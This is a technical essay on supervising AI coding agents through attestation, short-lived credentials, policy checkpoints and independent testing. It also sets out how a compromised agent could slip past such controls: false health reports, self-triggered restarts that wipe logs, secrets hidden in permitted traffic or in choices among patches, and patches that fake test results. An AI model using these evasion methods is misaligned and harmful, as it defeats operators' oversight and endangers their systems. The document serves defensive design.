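G(O, R) is the minimum of cap(O) and lim(R), so it cannot exceed cap(O), whatever the agent reports. A healthy report sets lim(R) to 2 and has no other effect, because a compromised agent would send the same report. An unhealthy report might set lim(R) to 1.

An agent that sends a required heartbeat gets more access than one that stays silent, but the heartbeat only restores access that cap(O) already allows. If cap(O) is 2 and silence sets lim(R) to 0, the next heartbeat raises the grant from 0 to 2, the level the agent would have had if the operator had never required heartbeats. If cap(O) is 1, the heartbeat restores only level 1. An operator would break the rule by setting cap(O) higher on the assumption that the heartbeat will reveal any trouble.

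The rule works only if O contains no self-reports. Docker's health status belongs in R even though the runtime stores it. The supervisor may make an extra observation in response to a report, and that observation may change cap(O). The supervisor must never skip a check because of a report, so the operator fixes the list of required observations in advance.

If an observation x is missing, the supervisor should assume the worst value it could have had:

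cap(O without x) = min over all v of cap(O with x = v).

Some digests would lead to level 0, so a missing digest also leads to level 0. A missing system-call record might only lower the ceiling to level 1, if the operator has decided that nothing in that record would justify removing read access.

### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, T is the interval between measurements and L is the lifetime of a credential. Any error or timeout counts as a refusal.

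```
on request q:
    p = process that sent q          # from the kernel
    i = instance containing p        # boot ID, container ID,
                                     # first process, its start time
    if i is not the approved instance:
        end the old approval and appraise i as new
    O = observe(i)                   # digest, settings, events, findings
    if a required part of O is missing or too old: refuse
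    if digest or settings differ from reference values: refuse
    if min(cap(O), lim(R)) < level that q needs: refuse
    if p has exited or i has changed: refuse
    issue a credential for q, valid for L seconds

every T seconds, for each instance with a credential:
    repeat the observations and comparisons
    if they pass: renew the credential when it is due
    otherwise:    revoke it, notify the proxy, save the logs
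```

The supervisor issues a credential only if it reaches the last line of the first block. It checks the process again just before that line because the process might have exited during the earlier steps. The request may name a branch, but the supervisor compares that name with the operator's job record, so the agent can choose only among permissions it already has.

The table applies the procedure to five requests from the coding agent. In the last three, the agent reports that it is healthy.

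| Situation | cap(O) | lim(R) | Grant | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches and the agent reports healthy | 2 | 2 | 2 | Issues a credential for one branch |
| Everything matches and the agent reports unhealthy | 2 | 1 | 1 | Refuses the push, saves the logs and alerts the operator |
| The digest differs | 0 | 2 | 0 | Refuses, revokes earlier credentials and sends the image for review |
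| The start time has changed | 0 until a new appraisal | 2 | 0 | Ends the old approval and appraises the new instance from the beginning |
| The supervisor cannot observe the container | 0 | 2 | 0 | Refuses, renews nothing and alerts the operator |

A different digest and a failed observation both lead to level 0, but they need different follow-up because the digest is evidence about the agent, while the failure may only mean that the supervisor is broken. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. An operator could suspend an agent that the supervisor cannot observe and reactivate it when observations resume. The separate states also keep operators from treating revocation as deletion, which would destroy the audit records.

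The same paper lists reasons to revoke an agent's authority that would not show up in any digest, such as a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a leaked credential or poisoned memory. The supervisor can learn of the first two from the operator's job system and revoke the credential when the job ends.

### MITRE's verdict matrix

Spina and colleagues use verdicts instead of levels. An appraiser gives each layer of evidence a pass, an alert or a fail, and a fixed matrix combines them:

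| Platform | Image | Kernel | Application | Overall | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Keep the grant |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Alert | Alert | Keep the grant and notify the relying party |
| Fail | Any | Any | Any | Fail | Revoke immediately |
| Any | Fail | Any | Any | Fail | Revoke immediately |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Any | Fail | Revoke |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Revoke |

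The overall verdict is the lowest of the layer results, where a fail ranks below an alert and an alert below a pass. The platform and image layers cannot return an alert, because a hash either matches or it doesn't. The operator can set the policy for each layer, such as the list of expected programs, but cannot change how the matrix combines the results. The matrix has no column for the workload's own report, so the verdict corresponds to cap(O).

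The matrix treats an inactive layer differently from a missing observation. A layer the operator has switched off counts as "not applicable" and cannot lower the result. For example, the draft's Workload profile covers only the platform and image layers, so a machine with a malicious kernel module loaded after boot could still get an overall pass. The draft requires the metadata to list the active layers, and the git proxy should check that list and refuse if a layer it needs is inactive.

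An alert leaves the grant in place, which suits a learning period but is risky for a credential, because the coding agent could keep pushing while it connects to an unknown server. Under the cap(O) rule, the operator could map an alert to level 1, so the agent keeps working but cannot push until someone looks at the alert.

### Renewing credentials only after a pass

A valid credential shows who its holder is, but an agent can have one while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. Researchers linked attestation to access control long before AI agents, including in work by Sailer and colleagues that *Attestation is All You Need* cites. An operator can make the same link by requiring attestation each time a credential comes up for renewal.

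*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes an agent platform that, like SPIRE, issues credentials based on observed properties. The credentials last a few minutes, and the platform revokes one by not issuing another. Spina and colleagues add the condition that a machine may receive or renew a SPIFFE credential only if its current verdict is a pass. If the verdict is a fail, the operator either revokes the existing credential or lets it expire.

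The draft lets each operator decide how to treat an alert. Under the matrix, the grant continues during an alert, but if the operator renews credentials only after a pass, an alert that outlasts the credential ends the grant anyway. The operator therefore has to decide explicitly whether to renew credentials during an alert.

Where the check happens also matters. According to SPIFFE, the SPIRE server signs certificates before any workload requests them, and the SPIRE agent on each node caches them. If only the server checked the verdict, the agent could still give a workload a certificate that the server had signed before the failure. The agent needs to check the verdict too, or discard its cached certificates when the verdict changes.

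When a machine fails attestation, Spina and colleagues recommend deploying a replacement instead of repairing it. The replacement cannot take over the failed machine's grants.

### How long access lasts after a revocation

If the operator revokes a credential only by refusing to renew it, the workload can use it until it expires. SPIFFE documents that SPIRE by default renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime L. At a random moment, the newest certificate therefore has between L/2 and L left, or 3L/4 on average. Adding the detection delay from the previous sections, with T as the measurement interval and A as the appraisal time, access after a violation lasts

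T/2 + A + 3L/4 on average, and at most T + A + L.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for signed tokens. Spina and colleagues recommend capping lifetimes at two to three times the measurement interval, or two to three minutes at their default interval of 60 seconds. Every row of the table assumes a 60-second measurement interval, an appraisal time of 1 second, and renewal at half the lifetime.

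| Credential lifetime | Average time until access ends | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 min 1 s | 3 min 1 s |
| 3 minutes | 2 min 46 s | 4 min 1 s |
| 5 minutes (SPIRE's default for tokens) | 4 min 16 s | 6 min 1 s |
| 1 hour (SPIRE's default for certificates) | 45 min 31 s | 61 min 1 s |

With the one-hour default, nearly all of the exposure comes from the credential's lifetime, so faster measurement would hardly help. SPIFFE warns that the expiry date on a SPIRE registration entry is for managing data and is not a security feature, so an operator can't rely on it to cut off access sooner.

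Active revocation can be much faster. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime, a system that attests Linux machines using a TPM. When a server ran a script that was not on its list of approved files, Keylime detected the violation in under a second, and the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to it after about three seconds. The test covered a single, easily recognised violation, and revocation works this way only if every other server receives the notice. A service that checks only a certificate's signature and expiry date would still accept a revoked one.

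A connection may stay open after its certificate expires. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Deployment Guide* for one agent project, Agent Harbor, states that existing connections continue until one side closes them. In the running example, the git proxy avoids both problems by checking with the supervisor on every push. Credential lifetime matters most for services that accept a credential without consulting the supervisor.

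### False revocations and outdated reference values

A supervisor that checks workloads frequently can revoke many sound ones even if each check is rarely wrong. A check every 60 seconds runs 1,440 times a day. If one check in 10,000 fails by mistake, an operator with 100 workloads has about 14 false revocations a day on average. Requiring two failures in a row would prevent most revocations caused by random errors but add 60 seconds to the detection delay. As a compromise, the supervisor could refuse new requests after the first failure and revoke existing credentials after the second.

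That does not help when the reference values are out of date, because the mismatch persists. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms by making attestation fail. An update usually reaches many machines at about the same time, so a whole fleet could fail attestation together. The experiment also found five ways for an attacker to evade the file measurements.

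The operator can prevent this by first adding the new digest to the approved list, then replacing the running instances, and removing the old digest only after the last old instance has stopped. *PRA-TLS* reports that generating the list of expected values dynamically reduces such failures. But if the list automatically accepts whatever the update server delivers, an attacker who controls that server can approve their own software.

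Operators can also find errors in a policy before enforcing it. Red Hat starts its signature checks on agent cards in an audit mode, which records failures without blocking anything. The operator turns on enforcement when the records show that legitimate cards pass. The check gives no protection until then, so the operator should set an end date for audit mode.

### When the supervisor fails

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when a check cannot run, and fails open if it allows them. Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows what can happen when many services depend on one system, in this case Service Control, which applies policies such as usage quotas to requests. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google added a new quota check on 29 May and released it region by region, but the faulty code never ran during that release. On 12 June someone inserted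 a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds. The blank fields sent Service Control into a crash loop, as ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* also describes.

Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open", according to a passage ebellani quotes in *google cloud s outage should not have happened*. That is reasonable for quotas, since an error only lets some customers exceed their limits for a while. If the coding agent's supervisor failed open, an attacker could get a push credential by crashing it. The supervisor therefore has to fail closed, and the operator has to accept some outages, about 44 minutes a month if the supervisor works 99.9% of the time.

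A second supervisor helps if the first one's hardware fails, but not if both load the same faulty policy. Operators should therefore release new reference values to a few machines first and reject any policy with blank fields. The supervisor can keep using the last valid policy for a limited time.

Credential lifetime also affects outages. If SPIRE's server stops, each workload can continue until its current certificate expires. With a three-minute lifetime, the first workloads lose access after 90 seconds and the last after three minutes. A longer lifetime gives the operator more time to repair the server, but it extends a revoked workload's access by the same amount. SPIFFE offers a setting for long outages that renews certificates when a chosen amount of time remains. That amount must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate lifetime must be at least 12 hours longer. If the operator only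 stops renewing a workload's 36-hour certificate, the workload could still use it for another 24 to 36 hours.

Recovery can also take longer than the outage. After repeated failures, a SPIRE agent with default settings may wait up to about four minutes before it tries the server again. This is longer than the three-minute lifetime, so an operator who chooses such short lifetimes should lower the maximum wait.

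MITRE's dead man's switch has a default window of 120 seconds, and the draft recommends replacing failed machines. A network fault of just over two minutes could therefore lead an automated system to replace every machine in a fleet. Spina and colleagues recommend human control over recovery, depending on how severe the failure is. If silence is the only sign of failure, an operator could suspend the machines and wait before replacing any.

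### A workload that reports itself unhealthy

A workload can trigger a restart by claiming to be unhealthy, because a report can lower the grant. Suppose the coding agent connects to an unknown server at 12:58 and reports a fault at 12:59. If the operator's system automatically replaces the container, it deletes the writable layer and any logs stored there. The new instance starts from the approved image, passes every check and requests a push credential at 13:01.

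The supervisor can prevent this if it has already written the connection to a log outside the sandbox. The workload must not be able to change or delete log entries, and the supervisor must write each event as it happens, because a copy made at shutdown would be too late. The supervisor files the event under both the job and the container, so the new instance's O at 13:01 includes the 12:58 connection. cap(O) therefore stays at level 1 until someone reviews that connection.

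An outside log preserves only what the supervisor recorded. To keep other evidence, the supervisor can pause the container and copy its writable layer and memory before stopping it. The workload might produce enough output to fill the disk, so its output needs a size limit and storage separate from the supervisor's records.

Repeated restarts use processor time and may disturb other workloads on the machine. The supervisor can count them in the same outside log and, for example, leave the container stopped after the third unexplained restart in one job. An attacker could use this limit to shut down the coding agent, but the attacker already controls that agent. To keep the damage from spreading to other workloads, the supervisor should let a report lower only the grant of the workload that sent it.

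## What measurement cannot show about an AI workload

Suppose two coding agents must fix the same bug in the company's web service, which accepts expired login tokens. The failing test checks that the service refuses a token that expired an hour ago. One agent writes a strict patch that refuses tokens as soon as they expire, and the other writes a lenient patch that accepts them for five more minutes. Both patches pass the test. Both agents started from the same image, opened the same files, ran the same programs and connected only to the model server and the git proxy. Their container IDs and start times differ, but these are unrelated to the patches.

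The supervisor's ceiling, cap(O), depends only on its observations O. If two workloads produce the same O, apart from details that don't affect the ceiling, the supervisor has to grant a push credential to both or to neither. Separating them requires a new observation, because a stricter threshold or a trained classifier would receive the same input for both.

Most records are not identical, but a weaker form of the limit still applies. Suppose a rule revokes every workload whose record falls in some set A. The rule's detection rate is the share of unsound workloads it revokes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound workloads it revokes. Let d be the largest gap between these two rates that any choice of A can achieve, a quantity statisticians call the total variation distance. Then, for every rule,

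detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d.

If d is 0.1 and the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of sound workloads, no rule can catch more than 11% of the unsound ones. An attacker who can practise against the same monitors will try to make d smaller.

### Why this happens so often with AI agents

A payroll program with a known digest and known settings does much the same thing every month, so its digest is fairly good evidence of its behaviour. An agent's digest is weaker evidence, because what the agent does next also depends on its prompt, retrieved text and random sampling of the model's output. One agent might have added the five extra minutes because of a note in the repository about clock differences between servers, while the other read the same note and ignored it. If the model runs behind another company's API, the supervisor cannot observe the computation that led the two agents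 to act differently.

Agents also write programs as they work. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) notes that code review is little help with a script that did not exist a second ago. File measurement can also miss such scripts, so Spina and colleagues recommend adding behavioural monitoring, but they acknowledge that an adversary who stays within the behavioural profile will not trigger it. A generated script can therefore escape both checks.

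The draft places prompt injection and training-data poisoning outside the scope of infrastructure attestation because these attacks work through data and leave the measured software unchanged. It allows for outside tools that look for statistical changes in a model's answers, but leaves the format of their evidence to a later version. Even a good tool of this kind would compare many answers over time and could easily miss one wrong patch.

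### The semantic gap

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed virtual-machine introspection in 2003 as a way to detect intruders from outside the machine they had broken into. Researchers in that field call the main difficulty the semantic gap: the monitor has the guest's raw memory, but it needs to know about processes, files and users. A similar gap separates every record of the coding agent's push from the fact the company cares about:

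| Where the record comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor, if the agent runs in a virtual machine | Network frames leaving the virtual card |
| Kernel beneath the agent | A git process writing bytes to a socket |
| Git proxy | A commit that changes two lines of `tokens.py` on the approved branch |
| Reviewer who knows the company's rules | A service that will accept tokens for five minutes after they expire |

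The kernel's source code lets introspection tools rebuild a list of processes from raw memory, but nothing comparable lets a tool conclude from the two changed lines that the change is wrong. The proxy can record that the strict and lenient patches differ, but choosing between them requires knowing what the company wants its tokens to do.

Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Spina and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a flag named `isAdmin` in a program's memory. The program then gives the attacker administrator privileges while running its normal code, and the monitors in the kernel receive no signal.

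An operator who hosts the model could also read its memory. Researchers can recover some concepts from a model's internal activity, but nobody has a guide to that activity as complete as the kernel's source code is for interpreting a process list.

### Permitted traffic and permitted behaviour

The coding agent has to send source code and test results to its model server, so the operator must permit that connection. *Attestation is All You Need* warns that a hijacked agent can put sensitive data into this traffic. This would be hard to detect because the connection is encrypted, the destination is on the approved list, and large requests are normal. A proxy could decrypt and inspect the requests, but it would be part of the trusted computing base for every prompt, and it would still have to determine which data the agent needed to send.

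Limiting how much data an agent can send out helps against bulk theft but not against the loss of a small secret. If an agent can do something in 16 equally acceptable ways, its choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information to anyone who knows the code, so 32 such choices can carry a 128-bit key. An operator could stop this only by removing the agent's freedom to choose, and that freedom is much of the reason for using an agent.

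The paper's own system, AEGIS, therefore checks whether the agent should have read the file in the first place, rather than searching outgoing data for secrets. This works well if the agent doesn't need the secret for its job, but it cannot protect the source code that the coding agent was assigned to edit.

The AEGIS paper also concedes that its guarantee is only as strong as the profile. If the profile omits a resource or sets too generous a limit, actions in the gap do not count as violations. The paper treats this as a problem of policy specification, not a flaw in the verifier, and wants people to review any profile that a template or a language model produced for a high-assurance system. The distinction is fair, but the operator still gets no warning of a gap, because the verifier reports no violation, just as it would for good behaviour. The paper's introduction describes violations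 as something hijacked agents "inevitably produce", but an agent hijacked into writing the lenient patch would produce none.

### Attesting properties instead of hashes

In 2004 Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, which attests what a program does or cannot do instead of which bytes it consists of. The method relies on a language runtime, such as the Java virtual machine. The runtime sits between the program and the operating system, so it can examine the program's code, monitor it as it runs and block some of its operations. A verifier uses hashes to confirm that the runtime is genuine, then trusts the runtime's reports about the program.

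Suppose an operator only requires that a program connect to no addresses other than two approved ones. If attestation relies on hashes, the operator has to approve every version that meets this requirement. Under semantic attestation, a new version needs no new approval, because the runtime can enforce the restriction and attest that it is in force. *Attestation is All You Need* places AEGIS and PRIMA in the same line of research. PRIMA, a 2006 system, extended integrity measurement to the flow of information between programs.

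No general method can determine from a program's code whether the program will ever do a particular thing, so a runtime must either enforce a property as the program runs or accept only programs simple enough to analyse. A runtime can enforce rules about what must never happen, because any violation occurs at a definite moment and the runtime can block it. Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to enforce. If an agent must eventually report every flaw it finds, staying silent today does not violate the rule, because the agent may still report tomorrow. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, lists rules of this kind as future work for Dogwood, a policy language for agents from Amazon Web Services. Adding a deadline, such as one hour after the discovery, lets a monitor check the rule, provided the monitor can detect when the agent has found a flaw.

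The runtime also has to execute all the relevant code. A Python runtime could restrict the agent's main program, but not the git, compilers and shells that the agent starts, because they run outside it. Someone must state the property as well. "The service refuses every token from the moment it expires" is precise enough to test or even prove, and it would rule out the lenient patch. In the example, nobody wrote this property down, and the operator supplied only one failing test.

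### Checking the output independently

The supervisor can examine the patch itself, whatever the state of the agent that wrote it. Before the git proxy forwards the push, the supervisor can run this procedure:

1. It takes the commit from the proxy and records its hash.
2. It starts a new container from an approved test image, with no credentials and no network.
3. It copies in the commit and replaces the test files with those from a branch that the agent cannot change.
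4. It runs the tests and stores the result outside the container.
5. If the tests pass, it allows the proxy to forward the commit with that hash and no other.

Strands Agents' *Available Sandboxes*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, explains how an operator's own code can run commands in the Docker container that the agent uses. This is convenient, but the agent may have altered the test program, the compiler or a library in that container, perhaps by accident, so it matters that tests run in a new one.

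Running the tests in a new container does not by itself make the result trustworthy, because the tests execute the agent's code. If the patch and the test program share a process, the result is another self-report, because a hostile patch can change the test program in memory or end the process with exit code 0 before any test has failed. A more careful design runs the patched service in one container and the test program in another. The test program sends requests, compares the answers with expected values that the service cannot read, and reports the result.

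Even an honest test result covers only the cases tested. Suppose the supervisor adds tests with tokens that expired at random moments in the past 24 hours. The lenient patch gives a wrong answer for the last five minutes of that period, or 1 token in 288. It passes n such tests with probability

(1 − 1/288)ⁿ,

which is about 50% for 200 tests and falls to 5% only at about 860. One test with a token that expired a second ago would expose it every time. A tester who thinks of that boundary does better than hundreds of random trials, and an attacker who wanted the fault to survive would choose a condition that nobody is likely to test.

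For the claim that a commit passes certain tests, the trusted computing base no longer includes the agent and its sandbox, but it now includes the test image, its libraries, the test program and the expected answers. This is usually a good trade because the operator can keep the test components small and rarely change them. It is less attractive for work such as a market summary, where checking the result may take as long as producing it.

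An operator can also have a second model review the output. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test in which agents tried for a total of nine hours to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and mistakenly approved one that contained write authority. NVIDIA's OpenShell then rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The reviewer's miss rate should be calculated from the number of proposals it ought to have refused, rather than from all 416 decisions. If it ought to have refused only 20, it missed 5% of them. The result is better evidence for putting a fixed check behind the model than for relying on the model alone. A fixed check could catch this error because write authority is easy to define, but nobody has an equally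 simple definition of a wrong patch.

### Sending every action through a policy point

An operator can also require the agent to get approval before each action. AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox in developer preview, works this way on Macs with Apple processors. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for tool servers and a gateway for network traffic. Each checkpoint submits the agent's action to a policy engine that uses Dogwood and denies any action that no rule permits. The operating system confines the agent so that, as AWS engineer Marc Brooker puts it, "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

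The checkpoints write to one shared history, so a rule can connect actions the agent performed with different tools. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Checkpoints also make generated code less of a problem, because the operator doesn't need to recognise a script in advance if every action it takes has to pass a checkpoint.

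One of Brooker's examples, a rule that an agent may run `git push` only after the tests pass, applies directly to the coding agent. Strands Box can enforce that order, but doing so provides no information about the patch. The lenient patch passes the tests, and an agent that can edit the tests can make any patch pass. Such a rule therefore works best with the independent check described above.

AWS concedes two gaps. If the operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces the grant, but reads and writes of that file do not reach the policy engine or its history. If the source code is among those files, the agent could run the tests, change `tokens.py` and push, and the history would contain the successful test and the push but not the change between them. The operator can avoid this by not granting direct access to the source files, so that the agent has to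 reach them through the interpreters.

The other gap is the size of the trusted computing base, which now includes the operating system's sandbox, two interpreters, the code that intercepts network protocols, the policy engine and the event history. Brooker says that AWS wrote this code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily, but he acknowledges that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. InfoQ warns that the policies are useless without a trustworthy event history, and that this history needs a retention policy because tool calls contain sensitive data.

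Rex, another open-source AWS project, restricts what scripts can do. It runs them in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. A script can open a file or make a connection only through Rex's library, which checks each operation against a policy before making the system call. An operator can thus let an agent read a log but not delete it, whatever script the agent writes. Rex adds its script engine, library and policy engine to the trusted computing base. It suits routine administration better than software development, where the agent needs compilers and test tools that were not written for Rex.

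The rules themselves may be wrong. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that uses a language model to draft policies from a company's documents, then analyses them with formal logic. Greenlight can find conflicting rules, or a path to a resource outside the agent's approved access, without trying every sequence of actions. It also lists the recorded calls that a proposed change would have blocked. People then approve the policy, and Greenlight can deploy it to Strands Box. The analysis can show that the rules imply a restriction, but not that it is the one the company needed.

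A correct policy may also not be enforced. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason to distinguish between configuring a boundary and observing that it holds. A supervisor can test this by starting a harmless container with the agent's exact settings, attempting connections that the policy forbids, and confirming from outside that none gets through. The test covers only the routes it tries. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers who get their infrastructure, agent runtime and security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work.

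According to Biometric Update, NVIDIA's Sentry design inspects the agent's activity from a separate data-processing unit and can, NVIDIA says, quarantine a workload within milliseconds. Some claims about enforcement then no longer depend on the host's software, but they do depend on the unit's hardware, firmware and monitoring software. The semantic gap remains, because the monitor still has to interpret what it records.

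### Granting less authority

An operator who cannot make an agent's misbehaviour more visible can still make it less costly. Let D be the most damage that an unsound workload could do with a credential. The expected loss from granting it is at most

P(B | O) × D,

where P(B | O) is the probability that the workload is unsound, given everything the supervisor has observed. If the supervisor cannot get this probability below 1% and D is $1 million, the bound is $10,000. Reducing D to $10,000 lowers the bound to $100, the same improvement as making the evidence a hundred times better. The reduction does not depend on detecting anything, so it also applies to workloads that look identical.

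Some policies limit D directly. Another of Brooker's examples caps an agent's use of a payments service at $100 a day, so an agent that misused the service unnoticed for 30 days could spend at most $3,000. The operator can restrict the coding agent's pushes to a branch that is not deployed to production automatically, so the lenient patch does no harm until someone merges it.

According to Observer, AWS chief executive Matt Garman has written that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to need fewer. The employee's permissions cover everything that person does, so they are generous for an agent with one task.

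Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source runtime that grants authority for a single tool call. The tool can access only the files and network addresses it needs, and it receives a stand-in for the real credential. As in the git example, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential. The operator must trust the kernel that enforces the limits, the proxy, the credential store and whoever wrote the limits for each tool. An attacker gains little by copying the stand-in, but during the call a hijacked agent can still use the real credential for any request the limits allow, including pushing the lenient patch.
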